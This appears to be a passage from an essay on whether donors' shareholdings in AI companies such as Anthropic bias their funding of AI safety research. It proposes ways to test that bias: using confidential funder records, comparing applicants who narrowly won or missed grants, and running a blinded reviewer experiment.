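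Schmidt's safety programme also began after he invested in Anthropic, so it has no earlier grants to compare. Tallinn gave both before and after 2021, which makes him more useful for this comparison, although outsiders recommend most of his fund's grants. Donors also choose when to buy. Someone who comes to trust Anthropic might therefore both buy its shares and stop funding its critics, and the shares would wrongly appear to have caused the change in funding. Sales that a donor did not choose would be better evidence. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 ended both Musk's and Tallinn's holdings, but private donors were making few safety grants then.

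Public records would be too incomplete for this work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that published papers and company announcements had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors. Researchers would need funders' files, including rejected applications, and the dates when donors traded their shares. A university could keep these confidential and publish only the totals.

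Researchers could use the same files to test whether grants change what recipients do later, by comparing applicants who just won an award with those who just missed one. The two groups are probably much alike, so if the winners later published less criticism of the donor's companies, the money would be the likely reason. The comparison would not cover people who read the list of excluded topics and never applied.

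A single funder could run a quicker test. Its reviewers would score proposals to look for dangerous flaws in an AI model. Half the reviewers would see proposals that name Claude, and the other half would see the same proposals naming a competitor's model. If a funder whose donor owned Anthropic shares gave the Claude versions lower scores, that would be good evidence of favouritism. The test could not detect a preference for the AI industry as a whole, because both versions would threaten an AI company.
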